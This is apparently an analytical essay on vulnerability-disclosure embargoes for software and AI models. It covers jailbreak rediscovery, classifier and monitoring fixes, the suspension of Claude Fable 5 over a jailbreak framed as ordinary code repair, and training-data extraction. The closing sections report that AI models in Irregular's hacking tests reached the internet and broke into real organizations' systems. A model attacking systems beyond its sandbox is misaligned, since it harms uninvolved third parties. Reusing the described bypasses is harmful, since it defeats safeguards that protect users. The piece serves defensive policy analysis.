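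These numbers replaced higher ones. The first version, from July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. For many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records, Google's automatic testing system or a single person had reported the same flaw twice. After the team checked the duplicates by hand, the Chrome and Firefox rates fell by about three percentage points.

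The corrected rates probably still underestimate how often different people find the same flaw. Criminals don't report what they find, and honest researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Records are also incomplete. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years. OpenSSL credited only Mehta, so this rediscovery is missing from the data. However, the study counted only people who reported flaws, so 12.7% isn't the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw.

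The timing of rediscovery may matter more than its overall rate. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Other people had found 6.9% of the Chrome flaws after one month and 10.2% after a year. If the risk had been even throughout the year, they would have found about 0.9% in the first month, so the actual figure was nearly eight times as high.

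Part of this is an artifact, because later finders have nothing to report once a patch is public. But it also fits what happened with Heartbleed. A new testing tool, or fresh interest in a piece of code, might lead several people to the same flaw at almost the same time. A short embargo is therefore less safe than the table suggests, and the years a flaw went unnoticed are weak evidence of how long it will stay secret after the first person finds it.

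### Attacks before and after publication

Unlike these two studies, a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras observed attackers, using records from 11 million computers. According to the summary in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), the study identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

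Both sides of the disclosure debate can use this study, because it shows how long attackers can exploit a flaw before the public knows about it (312 days) and how many more attacks can follow once the flaw is public. But the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm. A hundred thousand attempts against patched computers may do less damage than one successful attack on a carefully chosen target.

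The 312 days also don't measure the harm done by embargoes, because the vendor may not have known about the flaw for much of that time. If so, the attackers were keeping the secret, and no researcher's policy could have changed anything. Attackers had used all 18 flaws, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of secret flaws attackers find. But it shows that the absence of known attacks, which Intel relied on with Meltdown and Spectre, is weak evidence of safety.

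Most published flaws don't attract a rush of attackers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe a study by Householder and colleagues, who looked at 75,807 vulnerabilities and found public exploit code for 3,164, or about 4%. Where such code appeared, the median delay was 2 days and the mean was 91. So a researcher deciding whether to publish faces a small chance that exploit code will appear within days, and the mean delay isn't a useful guide to how long users have.

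Testing the model properly requires knowing when the vendor learned of each flaw and when the first attack took place. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for these dates in public, machine-readable records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found no dates for when the flaws were reported to vendors. Only 15.7% of the vulnerabilities had a dated record of a patch, and about two-thirds of the exploitation dates only showed when a catalog had listed the flaw. Vendors and coordinators could fill many of these gaps by publishing the history of each case after it closes. Until they do, outsiders can't work out how often attacks occur during an embargo.

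### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious vulnerability took a lot of skilled work. AI has made the search much easier. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new records in the public CVE catalog from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of people and organizations credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits. An AI system was listed as the finder in less than 3% of all records, but most records don't list any tool, so AI's real share is unknown.

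Embargoes don't appear to be failing so far, even though many more people are searching for weaknesses. In a sample of 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, but it included only 28 cases. The yearly medians are just below the program's current 120-day limit, so they may partly reflect the deadline rather than how fast vendors could work.

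The time to attack has barely changed either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among those it listed within 90 days of publication, the median listing has come 2 to 5 days after the CVE record every year since 2022. In each of those years, CISA listed 24% to 30% of them on or before the day the record appeared. The security company Mandiant reports a larger change. Its mean time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and in 2025 the first attack came an average of 7 days before the patch. However, most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

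Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady numbers. Defenders may be handling many more flaws as quickly as before, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogs capture. The second explanation would be much less reassuring, because attackers could catch up quickly. The researchers found that, within months, freely downloadable models match restricted ones at finding vulnerabilities.

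Whether more searching leads to more rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are to find. Ablon and Bogart describe a disagreement between Bruce Schneier, who thinks vulnerabilities are plentiful, and the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market. If a program has 1,000 findable flaws and an attacker finds 50 at random, any particular flaw has a 5% chance of being found. If AI lets the attacker find 500, the chance rises to 50%. But if the same AI also raises the number of findable flaws to 10,000, the chance is 5% again. In practice the finds won't be random. People who give similar models the same code will probably get overlapping results, which raises the rediscovery rate.

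One recent case looks like this kind of overlap. In the fall of 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, within six weeks of one another. Lbath and colleagues report attempts to exploit it before the embargo ended. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security companies Wiz and Calif and at OpenAI had found the flaws, and disclosure was due on October 22. Details leaked on October 20, and the PHP project published its disclosure the next day. A single case can't establish a rate, but this one shows that rediscovery, attempted exploitation and a leak can all happen within about a month and a half.

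AI services could also create a new way for secrets to leak. An engineer who pastes an embargoed report into a chatbot to get help with the patch gives a copy to another company. Depending on the service's terms, the text may stay in its logs or end up in training data. Embargo agreements that list who may see a report would have to cover these services too.

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as public, presumably because anyone with a similar model can find it too. They are assuming a rediscovery rate close to the table's invented 90%, or higher.

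Anthropic has kept the embargo but shortened it. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Until the end of 2026, it allows 90 days before publication. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details when a patch comes out or, if sooner, after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The target is 7 days for flaws attackers are already using. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will generally withhold the full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

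At a 90% rediscovery rate, cutting the embargo from 90 to 30 days reduces the expected attack-days in the table from 21 to 2.7, but only if the fix is ready by day 30. If the fix takes 60 days, keeping the flaw secret until then results in about 10 expected attack-days. Publishing on day 30 leads to 2.7 before publication and up to 30 more before the fix, even if all the readers together do no more damage than one secret attacker. Early publication would be worthwhile only if users prevented about three-quarters of the damage in the second month.

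Many open-source projects may not be able to meet a 30-day deadline. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of those reports were recent, so the final share should be higher. Elsewhere, Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programs that selected their reports more carefully. The programs differed in other ways too, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

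The threat of bad publicity does little to speed up a volunteer who has 40 other reports to read. The new policy tries to deal with this by having a person review each report. Anthropic also includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large batches. How well these measures work will probably matter more than the choice between 30 and 45 days.

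If AI could repair flaws as fast as it finds them, shorter embargoes would be much easier to justify. The evidence is mixed. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in five software environments whose flaws had no public write-ups or fixes. The agents scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of the 524 tests where a repair stopped the original attack, another attack worked.

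AI's effect on secrecy is clearer after a fix is released. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners, used public patches to write working browser attacks within hours. In another, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each was released. A silent fix therefore hides very little from capable attackers. Organizations are also slow to update, and Verizon reports that they had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

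### How easily can others rediscover a weakness in a model?

None of the rediscovery studies counted weaknesses in AI models, and there are reasons to expect a different result for them. Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks by trying many prompts, without reading any code, and someone experimenting on one company's model may find a jailbreak that also works on another's.

There may also be many jailbreaks to find. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier (most capable) models. This count depends on what counts as a separate jailbreak, since one fix could stop a hundred rewordings of the same trick. But if even a few dozen are distinct, the rediscovery rate for any one of them is not a good guide to the value of keeping it secret.

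If a model has 100 different universal jailbreaks and a determined attacker has a 2% chance of finding each one within a year, the attacker has an 87% chance of finding at least one, assuming the chances are independent. Each jailbreak is unlikely to be found by the standards of the software studies, but the attacker needs only one. Keeping a single jailbreak secret for 90 days therefore does little to stop this attacker. It does more to stop someone who would never have found a jailbreak alone but could paste a published one into a chat window.

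Secrecy protects more when jailbreaks are scarce. If a model has only two or three universal jailbreaks and each takes an expert weeks to find, publishing one gives attackers a technique that few of them could have found themselves. Better safeguards therefore strengthen the case for keeping the remaining jailbreaks secret, at least until the developer can block them.

In the model, whether secrecy reduces harm also depends on the kind of weakness. An early warning can prevent a large share of the damage from a prompt injection, but almost none of the damage from a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. For such a jailbreak, most of the benefit of disclosure comes from telling the developers who can strengthen their safeguards, while publishing the technique mainly adds attackers.

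Some weaknesses cause harm without an attacker, such as a tendency to confirm wrong doses of medicine. They put users at risk from the first day, so each week of secrecy adds to the harm, and it hardly matters whether anyone else rediscovers the weakness.

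## Can a weakness in a model be fixed while it is kept secret?

Keeping a weakness secret gives the developer time to fix it, so the case for an embargo depends on what the developer can do in that time. A software engineer who learns of a vulnerability can usually find the faulty lines of code and rewrite them. But a language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, set during training, and engineers can rarely identify the ones that make a jailbreak work. Developers have four main ways to respond instead.

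| Fix | Speed | Main costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Usually the slowest | Computing, new tests, possible loss of other abilities | Prompts unlike those used in the training |
| Adding or retraining a classifier | Days or weeks | Blocks on harmless requests, extra computing | New variants, and harmful requests that look ordinary |
| Changing the product around the model | Hours to switch a feature off, longer to redesign it | Lost or less convenient features | The same weakness in products that keep the feature |
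| Monitoring accounts | Immediate, if the monitoring already exists | Stored conversations, human reviewers | Answers the attacker gets before anyone notices |

Only retraining changes the model itself, and it can be expensive. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief on vulnerability disclosure for machine learning, describes a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3. The company could have corrected the training data and retrained the model, but decided the bug didn't justify the estimated $4.6 million. Giving an existing model some extra training costs much less, but the developer still has to check that the new version hasn't lost abilities or gained other weaknesses.

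A developer can make a classifier stricter or looser without changing the model. In August 2026, two months after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

For prompt injection, changing the product is often the most dependable fix. An email assistant that can't forward messages can't leak them that way, no matter how its model reacts to hidden text.

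Monitoring can work even when the developer doesn't know the technique. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation right after it answers. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Even at that rate, if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would face about 13 false alarms for every correct one. But since June 2026 the system has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

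Monitoring could also reduce the main uncertainty in an embargo, which is whether somebody else already has the technique. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. A developer with such records can search them for a newly reported technique. Vendors of ordinary software seldom have comparable records of attacks on their customers' computers. But the search won't find attackers who use the technique on another company's model, and it may miss those who have changed the technique.

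### Blocking a technique without removing the weakness

On July 11, 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities found that a type of prompt made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce long stretches of internet-style text, some of it word-for-word training data. They recovered more than ten thousand examples of training data with $200 worth of queries, and estimated that more queries would produce over ten times as many (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). Earlier tests had made ChatGPT look about 50 times more private than any previous model. The training that turned it into a chatbot had apparently hidden the memorized text without removing it.

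The team told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked by then, but the researchers believed OpenAI had blocked only their method. The model still had its training data memorized and could still stop behaving like a chatbot, so a very different prompt might have the same effect. To remove the weakness, OpenAI would have had to change what the model had memorized, which probably meant retraining it.

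Even the narrow fix may not have reached every copy of the model. After publication, a reporter for The Decoder tested a version on Microsoft's Azure cloud and apparently still got it to misbehave. Nasr and colleagues had found no other commercial model vulnerable to the attack, but *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes similar behavior in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not in GPT-5-mini. Its tests did not include any attempt to extract data.

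The embargo gave OpenAI time to block a cheap way of extracting personal information, but the secret was less secure than it looked. In early August, before OpenAI had heard anything, several other people came across the same odd behavior, and at least one posted about it. Like Nasr's team at first, they didn't realize that the text was training data. An attacker who realized this would have had the attack months before publication.

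Nasr and colleagues also wanted to warn companies not to use language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. That advice didn't depend on the technique and still applied after the fix. They could have published it in August, although if it had named ChatGPT, someone might have connected it with the odd outputs already online.

A developer can also respond to a report of one attack technique by defending against the whole class it belongs to. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes private tests of its classifiers by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found one at a time, but a universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. It did this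 before telling the public, and then described the attacks only in general terms. This is good evidence that developers can fix serious weaknesses in private. But Anthropic didn't say how long each fix took, so the case helps little in deciding how long an embargo should last.

### Four predictions from 2022

Lohn and Hoffman wrote before ChatGPT existed, and most of their examples are systems that recognize images, voices or unusual network activity. They expected weaknesses in machine learning to differ from software vulnerabilities in four ways. Patches would be harder to make, many systems would be inherently vulnerable, a weakness might affect only one user's copy, and published demonstrations would help real attackers less. The first two expectations, which concern fixing, have held up better than the last two.

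There was good reason to expect poor patches. In one competition to protect image classifiers from subtle changes to pictures meant to mislead them, the winning entry reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on over a billion images. It still misclassified altered pictures more than half the time.

Developers have since become much better at blocking known attacks on language models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defense could adapt to six jailbreak strategies, given one successful example of each. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each strategy, then retrained a classifier on these and on harmless requests. On average across three models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and that of variants it hadn't been trained on by 93.6%.

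The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues think this was partly because they trained it on the same kind of everyday requests they used in the test. They also prepared the unseen variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could study the new defense and keep changing the prompt until something worked. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer with one clear example of a jailbreak may need much less than 90 days to block it. Lohn and Hoffman expected fixes to be slow and imperfect. For language models, their prediction of imperfect fixes has proved more accurate than their prediction of slow ones.

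Lohn and Hoffman used "inherently vulnerable" to mean that a system has weaknesses its vendor knows about but can't or won't fix. This describes today's models well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every model it had tested. But one model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, while another released six months later took over seven hours. On a single model, getting help with biological misuse took around five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since smarter models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

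The bug bounty program 0DIN saw a similar trend in its collection of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. A vulnerable model can therefore be one that anyone can break in ten minutes or one that takes an expert a day. A fix that moves a model from the first group to the second is worth waiting for, even though it is incomplete.

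The prediction about individual users fits a phone that adapts to its owner's face. A trick that unlocks one phone might fail on the next, and the vendor would struggle to write a patch for both. Chatbots mostly run on the developer's servers, where millions of people use the same model. A jailbreak that works for one user therefore usually works for the rest, and a new classifier can protect all of them at once. This makes a chatbot easier to fix quietly than a program that every customer has to update. The main exceptions are businesses that have modified the model, run an older version, or get it through another company's cloud.

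Demonstrations of attacks have become much more useful to attackers than Lohn and Hoffman expected. They pointed out that a pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image-recognition system in most frames, but a single frame in which the pattern failed would be enough to reveal the launcher. A jailbreak doesn't depend on lighting or camera angles, and an attacker can copy the text and try again if it fails. The attack that Davies and colleagues used to break a model in 10 minutes was already public, and 0DIN knew all 11 of its jailbreaks before Fable 5 came out.

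Jailbreaks can also now unlock more valuable capabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a campaign, reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organizations, and the model did most of the work. Criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. These attackers may not have relied on published jailbreaks, but their campaigns make Lohn and Hoffman's advice to include more working demonstrations in disclosures look risky. The advice had a sound basis, because a security team often can't tell whether its own system is vulnerable without trying the attack. A developer could instead give the demonstration privately to the teams that have to run the test.

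### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An older Claude Opus model answered the blocked requests. Fortune (2026) reported early data suggesting that at least 95% of sessions never needed this fallback.

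Claims of jailbreaks came almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one that Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report by its researchers. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

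The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

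The fullest outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs.

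Anthropic called the jailbreak minor partly because it stayed within the safety margin. The weaker models that could find the same flaws included Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. "Minor" describes that case less well, because Anthropic's later list of what its classifiers should stop, published with a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, puts exploit development in a high-risk category. The safeguards were apparently meant to block this kind of output, even though this example gave attackers nothing new.

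Moussouris agreed with Anthropic about the danger and went further, arguing that the technique wasn't a real bypass because defenders make the same requests every day. Moussouris therefore thought that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defense. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the method easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security experts made a similar case in an open letter, described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

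This support is less independent than it looks, because Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, and Moussouris wrote that colleagues who backed the letter hadn't read it. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence, because anyone with the report and access to those models can repeat it. A source familiar with the government's thinking, however, told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The government had some reason to worry about what else a quick bypass might unlock in such a capable model, but the public evidence doesn't show that this one unlocked anything dangerous.

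Anthropic responded with the retrained classifier, which stopped over 99% of attempts. In a very small fraction of cases, the model might still give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The "over 99%" figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it can't predict how well the classifier would block a new one. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, even variants of known strategies got through more often. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would also have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the classifier works best alongside monitoring that detects repeated attempts.

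The extra false alarms affected ordinary programmers, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders now had to use a weaker model for everyday work while attackers could choose other models. Moussouris had been wrong to doubt that Anthropic could block the technique, but right about the side effects. If the weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the fix inconvenienced legitimate users for very little added security.

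Anthropic had the fix ready 18 days after the directive, well inside a 90-day embargo, though few developers will have such a strong incentive to hurry. Secrecy did little to protect users in the meantime, because the general idea of the technique was in the news by June 15, more than two weeks before the new classifier went into service. The coverage did no obvious harm because Fable 5 was offline. Taking a model offline protects its users without secrecy, but Anthropic had to cut off hundreds of millions of people to stop a technique that also worked elsewhere.

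### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could suspend and repair Fable 5 because it ran the model on servers that it or its partners controlled. Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that releasing weights "cannot feasibly be reversed" and that people with direct access to them can remove safety features.

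Each of the usual fixes then depends on the person running the model. The developer can publish a retrained version, but the old one keeps working, and an attacker has no reason to replace it. The developer can also supply a classifier, but the attacker can leave it out. There are no accounts to ban, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that the developer doesn't know how people use the model.

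An attacker may not need a jailbreak if a model's weights are open, because they can remove its safeguards instead. This used to require time and expertise, but it became much easier in the months before May 2026. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to get past its protections. Davies also saw much less progress on safeguards where attackers can change the weights.

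Governments and companies could still limit the spread of a dangerous model. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, a US ban could apply to the platforms that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out the computers to run them. This would make the model less attractive to ordinary businesses, but it wouldn't delete the copies people already have. US law also can't easily be enforced against facilities abroad, according to the same article.

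An embargo on a jailbreak in an open-weight model therefore does little to protect that model. An embargo makes more sense for a prompt injection, because the businesses running the model are the likely victims and want the repair. The developer can use the time to prepare a better version or a filter. It then has to announce the fix widely, since a silent fix would protect only people who downloaded the new version. A short embargo may still make sense for a jailbreak if it also works on models that other companies run on their own servers, because those companies can block it.

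## What does secrecy do to other AI developers?

A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a jailbreak first found on a rival's model, but someone has to tell the company about it, and often nobody does. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says that flaw reports often go to a single vendor. People who find a problem in one system usually don't check whether other companies' products have the same structural weakness. How much this matters depends on transfer, the tendency of a weakness found in one model to work on others.

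### Why models share weaknesses

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, then teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some also train on the output of other companies' models. Because their training is similar, these models tend to comply with similar kinds of harmful requests.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, is the best-known early demonstration that attacks developed on one AI model can work on others. The team developed attack texts on small open-weight models, then tried them on commercial models that they could only send messages to. Success rates varied widely, with the attacks working on about 87% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 66% to Google's PaLM 2, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. A request counted as a success if any of several texts worked. The team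 suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable partly because Vicuna, one of the small models, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. All of these models are now obsolete.

Many companies adapt an open-weight model instead of doing most of the training themselves, and that model can pass on its weaknesses to every product built on it. Products built on different models can also share a weakness if they share a design, as with the six coding assistants in which Wiz found the same blind spot.

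Developers also share suppliers. Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models' hacking abilities before release, works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Few organizations can do this work. A startup executive interviewed by CNBC named only two others, the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). A mistake at one supplier can therefore affect several of the largest developers.

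### How much transfers now

In *Involuntary Jailbreak*, Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025) tried a single prompt 100 times on each of a range of models. On most of the leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 90 attempts succeeded. They counted an attempt as a success if at least one of ten answers was unsafe, which is a fairly low bar, but the average number of unsafe answers was also high. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted the prompt, but they also refused many harmless requests, so part of their resistance may have come from excessive caution.

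Several weaker models failed to produce harmful answers because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, mixed up the safe and unsafe questions, while the full GPT-4.1 did what the prompt asked. If a rival's jailbreak fails on a developer's current model, it may therefore still work on the next, more capable one. Models that share a base can also respond differently to the same jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1 followed the prompt less consistently than V3, the model it was built on.

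A more recent test, reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), had much less dramatic results. Eleven known attacks on eight open-weight models raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three smaller models, the share rose by an average of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

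The benchmark shows how well public attacks work on models they mostly weren't designed for, although it wasn't built to measure transfer. Maple and colleagues warn that the larger models may have misunderstood some of the altered prompts or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. Developers may also have trained against attacks that had been public for some time. If so, attacks transfer best while they are new, which is when an embargo keeps most developers from hearing about them.

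### What an uninformed developer loses

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 during the embargo on the two jailbreaks of 2025. The CERT Coordination Center had already warned both companies, so they could have tested these models against the jailbreaks before release, although neither has said whether it did. X got its warning about a month later, so any model it had released in that month would have gone out without such a test.

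Companies that don't tell each other about weaknesses also repeat each other's work. Each has to discover a jailbreak technique, reproduce it and collect examples before it can train a classifier. Peng and colleagues built fairly effective defenses from one successful example of each jailbreak strategy, so a rival that receives a single example may avoid most of the search.

The argument against telling every affected company about a weakness is that one of them might leak it, but the strength of that argument depends on whether the finder plans to publish later. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models and each company needs 21 days to block it after hearing of it. If a researcher tells one company and publishes the technique on day 90, the other four are exposed for 90 days while the technique is secret and for 21 more while it is public, which makes 84 company-days of public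 exposure. If the researcher tells all five at the start and one of them leaks the technique halfway through their repairs, the total is about 53. The risk of a leak is therefore a poor reason to leave out the other companies if the technique will become public anyway.

The risk of a leak is a better reason to tell only one company if the researcher never intends to publish the technique. Over the first 90 days, telling one company results in 381 company-days of secret exposure, compared with 105 for telling all five. If a day of public exposure does 100 times as much damage as a day of secret exposure, telling all five is worse when it carries more than about a 5% chance of a leak. If public exposure is 1,000 times as damaging, the threshold is about 0.5%. But the uninformed companies remain exposed after day 90, so over a full year the thresholds rise to about 26% and 2.6%.

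These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI developers leak each other's secrets. Manion saw very few leaks in tens of thousands of software cases, which is encouraging. But a report can hurt a company even if nobody leaks it. Amazon, which also sells its own models, took its findings on Fable 5 to government officials, and the model was then offline for almost three weeks. A developer that remembers this may hesitate to tell competitors where its safeguards are weak.

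### The Irregular case

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organizations while taking tests that Irregular had built. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but they were connected to it.

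In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) dates the break-ins to May. Google's three did happen in May, but the known cases run from January to July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems. Nobody notices until August |
| April | The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic will report in July |
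| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gets into a website and changes its database |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models escaped a different test and broke into Hugging Face |
| July 24 | Anthropic, searching its own records, identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and begins contacting the affected organizations |
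| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved too |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| August 6 | News outlets report Meta's case |
| September | Anthropic reports the January incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three cases |

OpenAI's public announcement that its models had reached Hugging Face led Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever reached the internet during tests. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software vulnerability, so Irregular's mistake had nothing to do with that case. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started its check on July 23, looked through 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, the earliest of which had been in its records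 since April. The two organizations that Anthropic could contact hadn't noticed anything.

Irregular then passed the news on quickly. OpenAI (2026) heard from Irregular on July 29 and published six days later. Moon (2026) reported Meta's case on August 6 in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Google did not disclose its case until September 18, when it confirmed a story in The Wall Street Journal. Irregular said it had notified all relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, so Google had known for about seven weeks.

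On August 7, Irregular also declined to say publicly whether any clients besides the three known ones were affected, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said that by then it had told every developer involved. It may have had a duty of confidentiality to Google, but outsiders could not tell whether the list of affected clients was complete.

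#### The test environment

In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Irregular says its engineers gave a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real internet domain. In fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, typically after hundreds of steps, a model searched the open internet for the company and attacked the real one. Irregular says this happened in a single test scenario, which it has since disabled. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that in November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls hadn't been configured for the tests, mentioned time pressure, and said Irregular had corrected the error the same day.

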